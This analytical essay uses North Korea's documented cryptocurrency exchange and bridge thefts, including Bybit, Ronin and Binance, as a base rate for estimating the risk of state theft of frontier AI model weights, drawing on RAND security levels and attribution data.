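# North Korean cryptocurrency theft as a base rate for the theft of AI model weights

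## Why cryptocurrency theft is compared with the theft of model weights

In February 2025 North Korean state hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI (2025) publicly blamed North Korea within a week. In October 2026 the same hackers robbed a larger exchange, Binance. Moon (2026), in *Binance attackers used fake job interviews*, puts the loss at $6.34 billion. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) describes it as possibly the largest financial theft ever.

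Both companies make money by keeping other people's digital assets safe. A handful of AI developers seem to be in a similar position. They hold model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware and software can run the model. How likely is a state to steal the weights of a frontier model, meaning one at or near the best of its time?

There is very little direct evidence about how often states steal model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) identifies at least one leak, and perhaps a second, that put a leading model permanently beyond its developer's control. The press reports it cites are about leaked models from Meta and Mistral, and neither describes a break-in by a government. Even if states were stealing weights regularly, there might be little public evidence of it. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed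 said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A cryptocurrency theft is much harder to hide, because customers' money is gone and the transfers are recorded on a public ledger. North Korea's thefts therefore provide an unusually visible record of a state successfully attacking rich private companies.

The FBI calls the activity behind both thefts TraderTraitor. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the US Secret Service also blamed the group for the Binance theft. The FBI has tracked the group since 2022 for attacks on blockchain companies, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI Says North Korea Hacked Bybit as Details of $1.5B Heist Emerge*. News coverage often blames "the Lazarus Group" instead. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that Lazarus is an umbrella term for several teams in the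 3rd Bureau of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence service, and that TraderTraitor is one unit of that bureau. A list of Lazarus thefts can therefore be longer than a list of TraderTraitor thefts. In 2024 a senior US official said that cybercrime brought in around half of North Korea's foreign-currency earnings, and Recorded Future's *Lazarus Doesn't Need AGI* cites international sanctions monitors who tied the stolen cryptocurrency to the country's ballistic missiles and weapons of mass destruction.

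### The argument in premises

Written out, the comparison runs like this:

1. A state has repeatedly robbed rich firms whose survival depends on guarding a digital asset.
2. Model weights are also digital and valuable, and a thief who copies them can use them.
3. AI developers guard their weights with defences similar to those of the robbed firms.
4. So model weights face similar odds of theft.

The comparison is persuasive mainly because of premise 1. When hackers break into a hospital or a town hall, the victim may have spent too little on security, so the case is weak evidence of what a determined defender could do. An exchange has the money and the motive to defend itself, and Binance is the world's largest by trading volume (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). If a firm like that cannot keep a state out, an AI developer should not be confident that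 it can.

But cryptocurrency firms may have the means and the motive for good security and still lack it. The Wilson Center attributes much of the industry's trouble to a lack of basic "cyber hygiene" at start-ups that grew fast and treated security as an afterthought. It also suggests that North Korean hackers turned to cryptocurrency firms because the risk was low and the payouts high, whereas banks work under rigorous security rules. If so, the thefts show what happens to rich firms with weak security. Premise 1 would still be true, but the argument would fail at premise 3 for any AI developer whose security is closer to a bank's.

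Recorded Future argues that North Korea has reason to want frontier AI, because making its hackers 20 to 30 per cent more productive would bring in more stolen cryptocurrency. That argument is about motive, and it covers access to a capable model by any route, including a contractor's login. The comparison above instead concerns how likely a state is to succeed once it tries to steal model weights, and that state need not be North Korea.

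### Keys, wallets and weights

Cryptocurrency exists as entries on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The ledger assigns amounts to addresses, and each address has a private key, a secret number that authorises transfers from it. The network checks that a transfer has a valid signature made with that key, but it doesn't check who made the signature. No bank can reverse a fraudulent payment.

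An exchange is a company through which customers buy, sell and store cryptocurrency. It is also a custodian, because it holds coins on its customers' behalf. Exchanges must keep some coins ready for withdrawal, so they split their holdings between hot and cold wallets. The keys of a hot wallet are reachable online, which makes withdrawals quick and theft easier. Cold wallets, whose keys stay offline, usually hold most of the reserves. The Wilson Center also describes warm wallets, which are online but better protected than hot ones. The Bybit thieves struck during a routine transfer from a cold wallet to a warm one. An exchange authorises transfers through a system called a signing service. Many firms add a multisignature wallet, which moves funds only when several key holders approve, so one stolen key or one corrupt employee is not enough to steal them.

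A bridge is a service that moves value between blockchains. It typically takes in coins on one chain and issues matching tokens on another. The coins are held in a single pool, so a flaw in the bridge can expose all of them at once.

A thief can defeat any of these arrangements without getting hold of a key. The Bybit thieves altered what the company's employees saw on their screens, and the employees then approved the transfer that led to the theft.

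To steal weights, a thief has to obtain a copy of them. They are stored in one or more ordinary computer files, though very large ones. In 2024 RAND put frontier models in the range of terabytes and expected them to grow. RAND said a thief would also need the model's architecture, which is its structure before training begins, but might be able to infer it from the weights. The thief would also need computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Training GPT-4, by comparison, had cost a reported $78 million. A thief avoids that expense, along with the data gathering and research. These prices are from 2024, but the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running a stolen one supports premise 2.

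### Base rates and reference classes

Turning "similar odds" into a number requires a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a defined group of comparable cases, called the reference class. That frequency is the starting estimate for a new case.

Suppose a commuter wants to know the chance that someone will steal her bicycle from the station rack this year. If people keep 200 bicycles there and thieves took 10 of them last year, the base rate is 10 in 200, or 5 per cent. She could infer almost nothing from the ten thefts without also counting the 190 bicycles that nobody took. The rate also depends on which class of bicycles she counts. If thieves took 3 of the 20 expensive bicycles, the rate for that class is 15 per cent. If hers is expensive, that class resembles her case more closely, but it is so small that one more or one fewer theft would have changed the rate to 20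 or 10 per cent. If her lock is better than most, she should start from whichever rate she trusts and lower it.

Bybit and Binance are two of the custodians that North Korea robbed. Calculating a base rate also requires counting the exchanges, bridges and other custodians that it did not rob, and measuring how long each custodian was exposed. Even an accurate rate for custodians is only a starting point for AI developers, because the two cases may differ in the asset, the number of attempts, the attacker and the defender. Each difference would need a separate adjustment.

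The type of asset affects the comparison because a thief can transfer coins with one valid approval but has to move terabytes of weights out through a network that the developer can monitor.

A yearly rate of theft combines the attempt rate, which is the number of serious campaigns against a firm in a year, with the success probability, which is the chance that one such campaign ends in theft. Suppose that one campaign in ten succeeds, and that campaigns succeed or fail independently. A firm that faces one campaign a year then has a 10 per cent chance of suffering a theft that year, while a firm with the same defences that faces five has a chance of about 41 per cent (one minus 0.9 to the fifth power). RAND's estimates describe a single operation, and RAND similarly warns that the chance of at least one success is higher where many attempts are likely. An AI developer with no recorded thefts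 may therefore have strong defences, or may only have faced few serious campaigns.

The cryptocurrency record covers thefts by North Korea's hackers, and a state that wants model weights may be more skilled than North Korea or more worried about getting caught. Premise 3 is about the defender, whose security is hard to judge without considering the attacker, because a defence that stops a criminal gang may hardly slow an intelligence service.

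### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

In 2024, RAND published two scales. The first sorts operations into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to their people, time, money and prior access. The second defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and each is the protection a system needs against the category with the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints both scales and extends them from weights to research know-how.

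| Level | Attacker category | Rough upper size of one operation | What a system at this level should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Likely thwart them |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Likely thwart most of them |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Likely thwart them |
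| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, $10 million, with state resources | Likely thwart most of them |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, $1 billion, with state resources | Plausibly thwart most of them |

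The categories describe operations, and one country can run operations in several of them. OC5 covers only the handful of operations to which the most capable states give the highest priority. OC4 operations are far more common, and RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each carry out more than 100 a year. Since there are only a few frontier AI developers, such a state could target all of them every year and have most of its capacity left over. A developer at SL4 can expect to stop most OC4 operations, as the last column shows, but several attempts a year may still leave an uncomfortable chance of loss.

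The scale is based on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and describes its feasibility scores as a "center of mass" of their opinions, not as averages. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed deeply about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. That disagreement is a good reason to consult a count of real thefts alongside the scale, even if the count comes from another industry.

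In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible". *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of a standard for it, meant to give AI developers the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting.

Some published commitments are much lower. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one AI developer's policy that sets security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks. The developer acknowledges that well-resourced states might be interested in such models, but judges that higher levels, which would hinder innovation, are probably not warranted. Its actual defences may be better than its written commitment. RAND's threat model for SL2 leaves out insiders, although RAND calls them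 one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Protection against outsiders who take over an employee's computer, and so can pass for insiders, becomes a central aim only at SL3. The Bybit and Binance thieves both got in through the computers of software developers, who in Bybit's case worked for a supplier.

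## Compiling the record of thefts: what public blockchains show and what they miss

A large cryptocurrency theft can be followed almost as it happens. At about 4:20 pm Eastern Time on 29 October 2026, coins began leaving Binance's hot wallets. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency for governments and exchanges, reconstructs the next hour from public ledgers in *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026). Some of the stolen coins were stablecoins, tokens that their issuers can freeze, and the thief swapped $325 million of them for $285 million of ether, which nobody can freeze. The freezes had started by 5:14 pm. TRM Labs, a rival tracing firm, puts the total at $6.36 billion on ten blockchains in *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, and reports that most of it was gone in about 20 minutes.

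A theft can be visible on a public ledger for days before anyone notices it. In March 2022 North Korean hackers took about $625 million from the Ronin bridge, and the theft went unnoticed for six days, according to the security firm CertiK's *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* (2026). Because the ledger had recorded the transfers, investigators could still establish when the money left and how much was taken.

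### How analysts attribute a theft

An analyst starts from the victim's addresses and follows every transfer out of them. This quickly produces a list of addresses the thief controls, but doesn't reveal the thief's name. Thieves also try to make their transfers harder to trace. The wallet that launched the attack on Binance had received its funds through Tornado Cash, a mixing service that pools many users' coins so outsiders can't easily match deposits with withdrawals.

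The next step is to compare the thief's habits with those from earlier thefts. Chainalysis's review of 2025, which Asia Times republished, describes several habits of North Korean launderers. They move slightly over 60 per cent of the money in transfers below $500,000, while other thieves send over 60 per cent of theirs in transfers of $1 million to more than $10 million. They rely heavily on Chinese-language laundering services. They also tend to launder the money over about 45 days, using mixing services and DeFi (financial services run by programs on a blockchain) in the first five days and exchanges soon after, then converting it into ordinary money from about day 20.

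Habits are weak evidence by themselves, since another thief could share or copy them. Mixing between the proceeds of two thefts is stronger evidence. 品傳媒's *北韓駭客占今年加密駭案損失近89%* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of Chainalysis's findings, reports that money stolen from Binance mixed with money from Bitget, an exchange that had lost funds to suspected North Korean hackers a month earlier. The thief also reused old addresses, and many addresses received exactly one TRX, the coin of the Tron blockchain, before larger sums arrived. Chainalysis publicly named TraderTraitor about eight hours after the first transfer. TRM named the group at about the same time, and Reuters' *Blockchain analysis firm TRM says N. Korea behind $6.3 bil. Binance crypto* (2026) quotes the firm as saying it also relied on off-chain evidence.

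Attributing a theft to a state depends on off-chain evidence, which is anything that isn't on the ledger, such as malware on an employee's computer or a report from an intelligence agency. If coins from two thefts end up at one address, the same people probably handled both, but they could be hired launderers with other customers. The link to North Korea has to come from cases in which investigators had off-chain evidence. Analysts then extend it to other thefts through shared addresses and habits, so a mistake in an early case could spread to later ones. The tracing firm Elliptic concedes that attribution "is not an exact science" (quoted in SecurityWeek, 2025). CertiK reports that in at least five major exchange hacks, investigators at first suspected the exchange's own staff because the attackers knew so much about how the firm worked.

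Government statements usually come last. The FBI blamed North Korea two days after the Binance theft and five days after the Bybit theft, but took nearly seven months to blame it for the theft of $308 million from DMM Bitcoin, a Japanese exchange, in May 2024. A list based on government statements will therefore miss some recent cases, especially smaller ones.

The firms and the governments also don't attribute thefts independently. The best public list of thefts comes from *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a report by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven countries that watches for breaches of UN sanctions on North Korea. The MSMT attributed the thefts on its list in coordination with Chainalysis and Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. When Chainalysis and the MSMT agree about a case, they may be drawing on the same analysis.

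### North Korea's denials

North Korea denies involvement in the Binance theft. Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister, called the FBI's announcement "a trite provocation" (Kim and Kim, 2026, *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack and criticizes FBI probe*). In her full statement, which 凤凰网 carries in Chinese in *金与正回应“币安加密货币被盗与朝鲜有关”* (2026), she lists the Bybit accusation as an earlier falsehood. She also hints at an American motive by pointing to Washington's stated plan to keep confiscated cryptocurrency as a strategic reserve and inviting readers to ask who would end up with any recovered coins. Yonhap's *N. Korean leader's sister blasts FBI's crypto theft probe as 'political provocation'* (2026) reports that a South Korean official called the statement unusual.

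The denial should hardly change anyone's estimate, because North Korea has denied most of the cyberattacks blamed on it and would have reason to deny this one whether or not it was guilty. Kim's statement also doesn't explain why the Binance money mixed with the Bitget money. A better reason for caution is that outsiders have to take much of the off-chain evidence on trust, from a government hostile to North Korea and from companies that sell services to governments. This matters little for Bybit or Binance, where several organisations reached the same conclusion, but more for a $3 million theft that a single firm attributes to North Korea without publishing its reasons.

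### Yearly totals

The table gives the value and number of North Korean thefts according to five organisations. An asterisk marks a figure derived from the organisation's published numbers.

| Period | Chainalysis | Elliptic | MSMT | CertiK | TRM Labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | $1.35 billion | – | – | – |
| 2023 | – | – | about $0.8 billion* | – | – |
| 2024 | $1.34 billion* | about $0.7 billion* | $1.19 billion, 31 thefts | – | – |
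| 2025 | $2.02 billion, 74% fewer known attacks than in 2024 | over $2 billion, at least 34 thefts (to early October) | $1.65 billion, 9 thefts (to September) | $2.06 billion, 79 thefts | – |
| 2026 | at least $6.5 billion*, about 35 to 40 thefts* (to 29 October) | – | – | $0.62 billion, 7 thefts (to April) | $7.4 billion (to 30 October) |
| Longer period | $13.24 billion since 2021 | – | – | $6.75 billion, 263 thefts, 2016 to early 2026 | $12.8 billion, 100 thefts since 2017 |

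Some figures are derived from year-on-year comparisons. Chainalysis's 2024 total is its 2025 figure minus the $681 million by which it says thefts grew. Elliptic's 2024 total comes from its statement that the amount stolen in 2025 was almost three times the previous year's. The MSMT says thefts in 2024 were worth about 50 per cent more than in 2023.

Chainalysis's 2026 data puts the total stolen since the start of 2021 at $13.24 billion. Its running total at the end of 2025 was at least $6.75 billion, which leaves about $6.5 billion or more for 2026. The 2026 total couldn't be that high without Binance, so the data must include it, although 品傳媒 notes that reports of the data don't say so. Chainalysis also puts the average North Korean theft in 2026 at $185.65 million. Dividing $6.5 billion by that average gives about 35 thefts, or about 40 if TRM's higher total is right.

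The MSMT's figure for 2025 stops in September. In January 2026, the US State Department said North Korea had stolen another $400 million since the team's report, bringing the year's total to more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

Figures for earlier years are less reliable. According to Kim and Kim, South Korea's spy agency estimated in December 2022 that North Korea had stolen about $1.1 billion in virtual assets over the previous five years, but Elliptic puts the thefts in 2022 alone at $1.35 billion. Counts of thefts over longer periods also differ widely. CertiK lists 263, a figure it takes from the independent researcher Taylor Monahan, while TRM lists 100 for nearly the same period.

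### Why the sources agree on the money and not on the count

For 2025, Chainalysis and CertiK differ by only 2 per cent on value. This agreement isn't strong confirmation, because it comes mostly from Bybit, which accounts for about $1.46 billion of every total. Without Bybit, the MSMT counts about $0.19 billion up to September, while Elliptic counts at least $0.54 billion up to early October. In 2024, when there was no theft on that scale, the totals ranged from about $0.7 billion to $1.34 billion. Elliptic's was the lowest that year, so it doesn't consistently count more than the others.

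The counts for 2025 run from nine to 79. Chainalysis reports a 74 per cent fall in known attacks but gives no total in the text of its review. A fall of that size from the MSMT's 31 thefts in 2024 would leave eight, so Chainalysis's own number may be around ten. That number can't be checked case by case, because the firm's head of national security intelligence declined to say which incidents other than Bybit it blames on North Korea, according to The Record's *Over $3.4 billion in crypto stolen throughout 2025* (2025).

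Much of the gap comes from small thefts. CertiK says that mainstream tallies miss hundreds of thefts from individuals, company founders and small DeFi services. The figures fit that explanation, because the longer lists have smaller average thefts. Leaving out Bybit, the average theft in 2025 was about $23 million on the MSMT's list, $16 million on Elliptic's and $8 million on CertiK's.

Size can't be the whole explanation, because the MSMT's list includes thefts as small as $200,000. The organisations also seem to disagree about how much evidence is enough. The MSMT includes only thefts it can attribute "with a high degree of certainty". Elliptic also counted only the thefts it was certain about, according to DL News (2025), but found at least 34 in roughly the period in which the MSMT found nine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bybit Theft Drives Record-Breaking $2bn Haul for North Korea* (2025)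 names three more thefts, from LND.fi, WOO X and Seedify, that Elliptic describes as publicly attributed to North Korea but that are not on the MSMT's list.

It is therefore uncertain whether North Korea attacked less often in 2025. Chainalysis suggests that the hackers slowed down after Bybit because they were busy laundering the money, but it acknowledges that the known attacks may be only the most visible part of what they did. The MSMT's nine thefts in nine months work out to 12 a year, and CertiK's count of 79 is more than six times that. Dividing both counts by the same number of firms would give yearly probabilities of theft that differ by the same factor.

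### A few thefts make up most of the money

TRM's 100 thefts total $12.8 billion, and five of them (Binance, Bybit, Ronin, Bitget and DMM Bitcoin) account for $9.1 billion. The Binance theft alone makes up about half of everything TRM says North Korea has stolen since 2017.

The MSMT's list shows the rest of the distribution, because it gives a date, a victim and a sum for each of its 40 thefts. The median theft was worth about $8 million, and the Bybit theft was roughly 180 times as large. Four thefts of over $100 million each make up 81 per cent of the total, while 21 thefts of less than $10 million each add up to $69 million, or 2.4 per cent.

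The groups behind the thefts differ just as much. TraderTraitor carried out 14 of the 40 and took 91 per cent of the money. The MSMT blames another ten, worth about $23 million altogether, on North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

Because losses are so uneven, the amount stolen is a poor measure of how often thefts happen. By TRM's figures, North Korea's thefts in 2026 were worth about $1 billion before the Binance theft, which alone raised the total to $7.4 billion. North Korea's share of all cryptocurrency losses, which Chainalysis says rose from 15 per cent in 2021 to nearly 89 per cent in 2026, is a poor measure of frequency for the same reason.

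The total amount stolen is the right figure for estimating how much money North Korea has for weapons, or how much an insurer should hold in reserve. A firm that wants to know its chance of being a victim this year needs the number of thefts. The size of each theft is still useful because it gives a rough idea of what kind of firm the victim was. A $200,000 theft from a tiny start-up is weak evidence about the odds for a company with a professional security team. Setting a minimum size is a crude way to exclude such cases. On the MSMT's list, a minimum of $10 million would remove half of the thefts and almost none of the money.

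### What the blockchain does not record

Failed attacks are the largest gap in the record. If a developer ignores a fake job offer, or a security team finds the malware in time, the attack leaves no trace on the blockchain. The blockchain therefore can't show how many campaigns North Korea ran, and the probability that a single campaign succeeds remains unknown.

A few failed thefts do leave a public record. In September 2025 attackers tricked a user of Venus Protocol, a DeFi lending service, into handing over control of a $13 million account. Monitoring software had flagged suspicious activity 18 hours earlier. Venus paused its service within 20 minutes of the malicious transaction and recovered all the funds within 12 hours, according to Chainalysis's 2025 review, which doesn't identify the attackers. Most blocked attacks presumably end much earlier and leave no public record.

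Public blockchains also don't show intrusions that end without a theft. CertiK reports that North Korean workers have infiltrated dozens of DeFi services, and that TraderTraitor sometimes waits six months or more between breaking in and stealing. If a company removes an intruder before they steal anything, its blockchain record looks the same as that of a company nobody attacked.

A theft can look like an ordinary payment on a blockchain, so an outsider may be unable to recognise it unless the wallet's owner reports it. Chainalysis notes that several of the Binance wallets appeared to send funds through ordinary signed transfers. Binance could hardly have hidden the loss of $6 billion of its customers' money, but a small firm that loses its own funds might stay silent. Help Net Security's *North Korean hackers stole over $2 billion in cryptocurrency this year* (2025) reports that Elliptic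 believes some thefts go unreported, and that it knows of many others that look North Korean but has too little evidence to attribute them. Chainalysis adds that tracing misses some handovers, such as when a thief gives someone a private key or sells coins privately for cash.

Wrong attributions inflate the published counts, but these omissions probably lower them by more, since both Elliptic and the MSMT say they left out cases they suspected.

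### A rule for including a case

A list for calculating a base rate should contain cases that other people can check. Its victims should also belong to a group that someone can count. The following rule is one way to meet both needs:

1. The victim is a named company or service that held cryptocurrency for other people. Thefts from private individuals don't count.
2. At least $10 million left the victim's control without its genuine consent, valued on the day of the theft. The case still counts if someone later froze or recovered the money.
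3. A government has publicly blamed North Korea for that particular theft, or at least two analytics firms have.
4. One intrusion counts once, however many wallets or blockchains the thief emptied. A later intrusion at the same company is a new case.
5. The theft happened in January 2024 or later, because the MSMT's list of individual victims starts there.

The second condition shortens the list the most and is also the most arbitrary. A minimum of $100 million would leave four of the MSMT's 40 thefts, too few for a stable rate. With no minimum, ten of the 40 would be the small thefts by IT workers.

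With the minimum at $10 million, 19 of the 40 remain, or about 11 a year over the 21 months that the list covers. A few of those may drop out under the first condition, depending on what the victim did for its customers. Several later thefts qualify. South Korean officials have accused North Korea of taking $30 million from the exchange Upbit in late 2025, and both Chainalysis and TRM blame North Korea for the thefts from Bitget and Binance. Thefts that only one firm attributes to North Korea can go on a separate list, which gives a second, higher estimate.

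## Which firms were robbed, and how the choice of target changed

North Korea's hackers robbed banks before they robbed cryptocurrency firms. Their best-known bank theft, from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, went through SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use to order international payments. According to CertiK's *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*, SWIFT's central controls and later security upgrades made such thefts hard to repeat on a large scale. Cryptocurrency exchanges were easier targets because many kept customers' coins in hot wallets with little monitoring.

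The table lists the main thefts since then. The sums for Bithumb, Coincheck, Harmony, Drift and KelpDAO are CertiK's.

| Date | Victim | Kind of target | Sum stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Bithumb | Exchange | $14 million |
| 2018 | Coincheck | Exchange | $530 million |
| March 2022 | Ronin | Bridge | $540 million to $625 million |
| June 2022 | Harmony | Bridge | $100 million |
| May 2024 | DMM Bitcoin | Exchange | $308 million |
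| July 2024 | WazirX | Exchange | $230 million to $235 million |
| February 2025 | Bybit | Exchange | $1.46 billion |
| April 2026 | Drift | DeFi service | $285 million |
| April 2026 | KelpDAO | DeFi service | $291 million |
| September 2026 | Bitget | Exchange | $387.5 million |
| October 2026 | Binance | Exchange | $6.34 billion |

The amounts stolen did not grow steadily. Most of the early victims were small Korean and Japanese exchanges, but the Coincheck theft was about as large as the Ronin theft four years later. CertiK attributes the Coincheck theft to North Korea without giving its evidence, which makes this attribution less certain than the later ones.

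### The Ronin theft

By 2022 the hackers had moved on to bridges and other DeFi services, which held billions of dollars and often had minimal security. Their largest theft that year was from Ronin, a blockchain that Sky Mavis built for its game Axie Infinity. Players used Ronin's bridge to bring in ether and the stablecoin USDC from Ethereum, and the bridge held all the deposits in one pool.

Nine computers called validators controlled withdrawals from that pool. The bridge paid out whenever five of them signed, so anyone who could produce five signatures could take everything. Because Sky Mavis ran four of the validators itself, a thief who broke into its network would need only one more signature.

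Sky Mavis had made that signature easy to get. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the company's own account of the theft, the game had so many users in November 2021 that Sky Mavis asked for help from Axie DAO, which ran one of the other validators. Axie DAO gave Sky Mavis permission to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

The hackers got in through an employee. Sky Mavis says only that the person fell for a spear-phishing attack, a deceptive message written for a particular target. The Block's *How a fake job offer* (2022), citing anonymous sources, reported that a senior engineer had applied for a job at a company that didn't exist. CertiK adds that the engineer went through several interviews, then opened a job offer PDF that contained spyware.

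From there the hackers reached Sky Mavis's four validators. They then used a company server that handled free transactions to obtain Axie DAO's signature. On 23 March 2022 they withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC in two transactions. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals and discovered the theft on 29 March only because a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether.

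The Block values the theft at $540 million, while CertiK puts it at about $625 million. The gap probably comes from the price of ether, which rose in the six days before anyone noticed the loss. The lower figure is better for a list that values coins on the day of the theft.

Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that Sky Mavis had set the threshold at five approvals because some validators kept falling behind the rest of the network. After the theft, Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight and blamed the small number of validators for making the attack easy. But the validators' lack of independence mattered at least as much. Five approvals were supposed to mean that several parties had agreed to a withdrawal, yet a single break-in at Sky Mavis produced all five.

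Three months later the hackers took $100 million from the Harmony bridge. CertiK attributes both thefts to the same weakness, a handful of keys that controlled the whole pool.

### Back to exchanges, and then both at once

In 2023 TraderTraitor returned to exchanges and payment companies. CertiK lists among its victims the exchanges CoinEx and Poloniex and the payment firms Alphapo and CoinsPaid, all robbed that year. The thefts from DMM Bitcoin in Japan and WazirX in India followed in 2024. ThaiCERT's *North Korean hackers stole over $1.34 billion worth of cryptocurrency in 2024* (2024) reports that Chainalysis counted 47 North Korean attacks that year. If Chainalysis measured the 74 per cent fall it reported for 2025 from that count, there were about 12 attacks in 2025.

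Bybit was one of those 12 or so. In December 2025 Chainalysis concluded that the hackers were moving from DeFi towards centralised exchanges, according to Asia News Network's *North Korea leads global crypto hacks with $2 billion in 2025*. The hackers' next two large thefts, four months later, were both from DeFi services.

The first theft, on 1 April 2026, was from Drift, an exchange that runs as a program on the Solana blockchain. According to CertiK, the operation took six months. The hackers hired intermediaries, who weren't North Korean, to meet Drift's contributors at cryptocurrency conferences. The intermediaries had complete professional identities and deposited millions of dollars. The hackers used these relationships to compromise contributors' devices and gain the approvals needed to change Drift's rules.

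In March the hackers created a worthless token and traded it among themselves so that it appeared to have a market price. On 27 March they removed the waiting period for administrative changes, which would have given Drift time to notice and object. They also collected approvals in advance, using a Solana feature that allows a signed transaction to be carried out later. On 1 April they inflated the token's price, switched off Drift's withdrawal safeguards and used the token as collateral to borrow about $285 million in genuine coins. The last stage took a few minutes.

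KelpDAO, another DeFi service, lost about $291 million later that month. ChainUp's *North Korea Crypto Hack Report 2026*, which summarises TRM Labs' findings, says the two thefts were only 3 per cent of the year's incidents up to the end of April, but North Korea was responsible for 76 per cent of the money hackers stole from the industry in those months. Greig reports that the FBI blames TraderTraitor for the KelpDAO theft. CertiK attributes the Drift theft to AppleJeus, a different North Korean group, and TRM also blames North Korea for it. Both thefts should therefore be counted in a base rate.

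The hackers were robbing large exchanges again by September. On 24 September they took about $387.5 million from Bitget's hot and warm wallets. Bitget first estimated the loss at $351.6 million, but found more affected transfers when it reviewed the transactions (Mascellino, 2026, *Bitget Restarts Bitcoin Withdrawals Following $387.5m Wallet Breach*). A flaw in an outside supplier's security product had given the hackers high-level internal credentials, which let them send withdrawal commands that bypassed Bitget's risk controls. Bitget's chief executive, Gracy Chen, said the hackers tricked the internal approval system and never took the private keys (Grigera Naón, 2026, *North Korea accused of plundering Bitget for $387 million*).

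Chen blamed North Korea within a day. She cited internet addresses, patterns of behaviour and traces on the blockchain (Greig, 2026, *Crypto CEO accuses North Korea of stealing $387 million from Bitget platform*). The case became stronger in October, when money from Bitget mixed with money from Binance.

### Three explanations for the changes

The hackers moved from exchanges to bridges and back again. They may go where the most money is pooled, where defences are weakest, or where they can reuse a technique that has just worked. All three explanations could be true at once, but each fits some of the dates better than others.

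**Pooled money.** Bridges collected billions of dollars in a few places shortly before the hackers attacked them, and the two largest thefts on record were from very large exchanges. But pooled money can't by itself explain when the hackers changed targets. Binance was already the world's largest exchange in 2022, when they robbed Ronin, a bridge built for a game. Binance even led a $150 million investment in the game's developer, Sky Mavis, that helped repay Ronin's users. If the hackers had gone where the most money was, they should have robbed Binance years earlier. They may have tried and failed, since the public record leaves out most failed attacks.

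The average size of a theft is also weak evidence for this explanation. Greig reports that the average loss per North Korean attack rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026, as it might if the hackers were choosing ever larger pools, but the whole increase comes from Binance. TRM's total for 2026 and the roughly 40 thefts it implies give an average of about $27 million without Binance, which is lower than the 2021 figure. A better test would compare, year by year, the reserves of the firms that the hackers robbed with the reserves of those they didn't.

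CertiK relies heavily on weak defences to explain why the hackers changed targets. It says they left banks when banks improved their security, and left exchanges for bridges when exchanges did the same. The Ronin theft fits this explanation well, because Ronin had a forgotten permission and lacked monitoring. The return to exchanges fits less well, because Bybit's coins were in a cold wallet that needed several people's approval, as security advisers had been recommending. Drift wasn't an easy target either, if robbing it took six months and millions of dollars in deposits.

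Still, the hackers might choose the easiest target that is worth robbing, and that target could be getting harder to rob as the industry improves its security. CertiK's comparison of Ronin, Bybit and Drift supports this reading, because each theft took more preparation than the one before. But the explanation can become circular, because almost any victim looks weak once investigators know how the hackers got in. To test it, someone would have to rank firms by security before the thefts and then check whether the hackers robbed the lowest-ranked ones.

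The hackers seem to keep their techniques for longer than they favour any one kind of victim. A fake job offer worked against a game company and, more than four years later, against Binance, the world's largest exchange. The hackers robbed Harmony three months after Ronin, and both times they needed only a few keys. At both Bybit and Bitget, they got the victim's own approval process to authorise the theft, so they didn't need to steal a private key.

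This explanation also has gaps. After Bybit, the hackers had good reason to try the same thing on other large exchanges, yet their next theft of more than $300 million from an exchange came 19 months later, at Bitget. Other exchanges may have fixed the weakness, or the hackers may have been busy laundering the money. Another gap is that the operation against Drift, which used hired strangers at conferences, was largely new.

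Two features of the record make all three explanations harder to test. First, hackers can choose a target long before they rob it. A six-month operation against Drift must have begun around October 2025, so the hackers were already working on a DeFi target when Chainalysis described their move towards exchanges. Second, the record combines thefts by several teams, so some of what looks like a change of strategy may be AppleJeus and TraderTraitor each continuing to attack its own kind of target.

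The dates best fit hackers who pursue many rich targets at once and rob whichever ones they can breach with their current techniques. The money a firm holds makes it worth the effort, but whether and when it is robbed depends on its weaknesses and the techniques available to the hackers.

### What this means for a base rate

If large holdings attract attackers, the average theft rate across large and small custodians understates the risk to the largest. If frontier model weights attract attackers in the same way, an estimate of the risk to a frontier AI developer should rely more on the record of the biggest exchanges.

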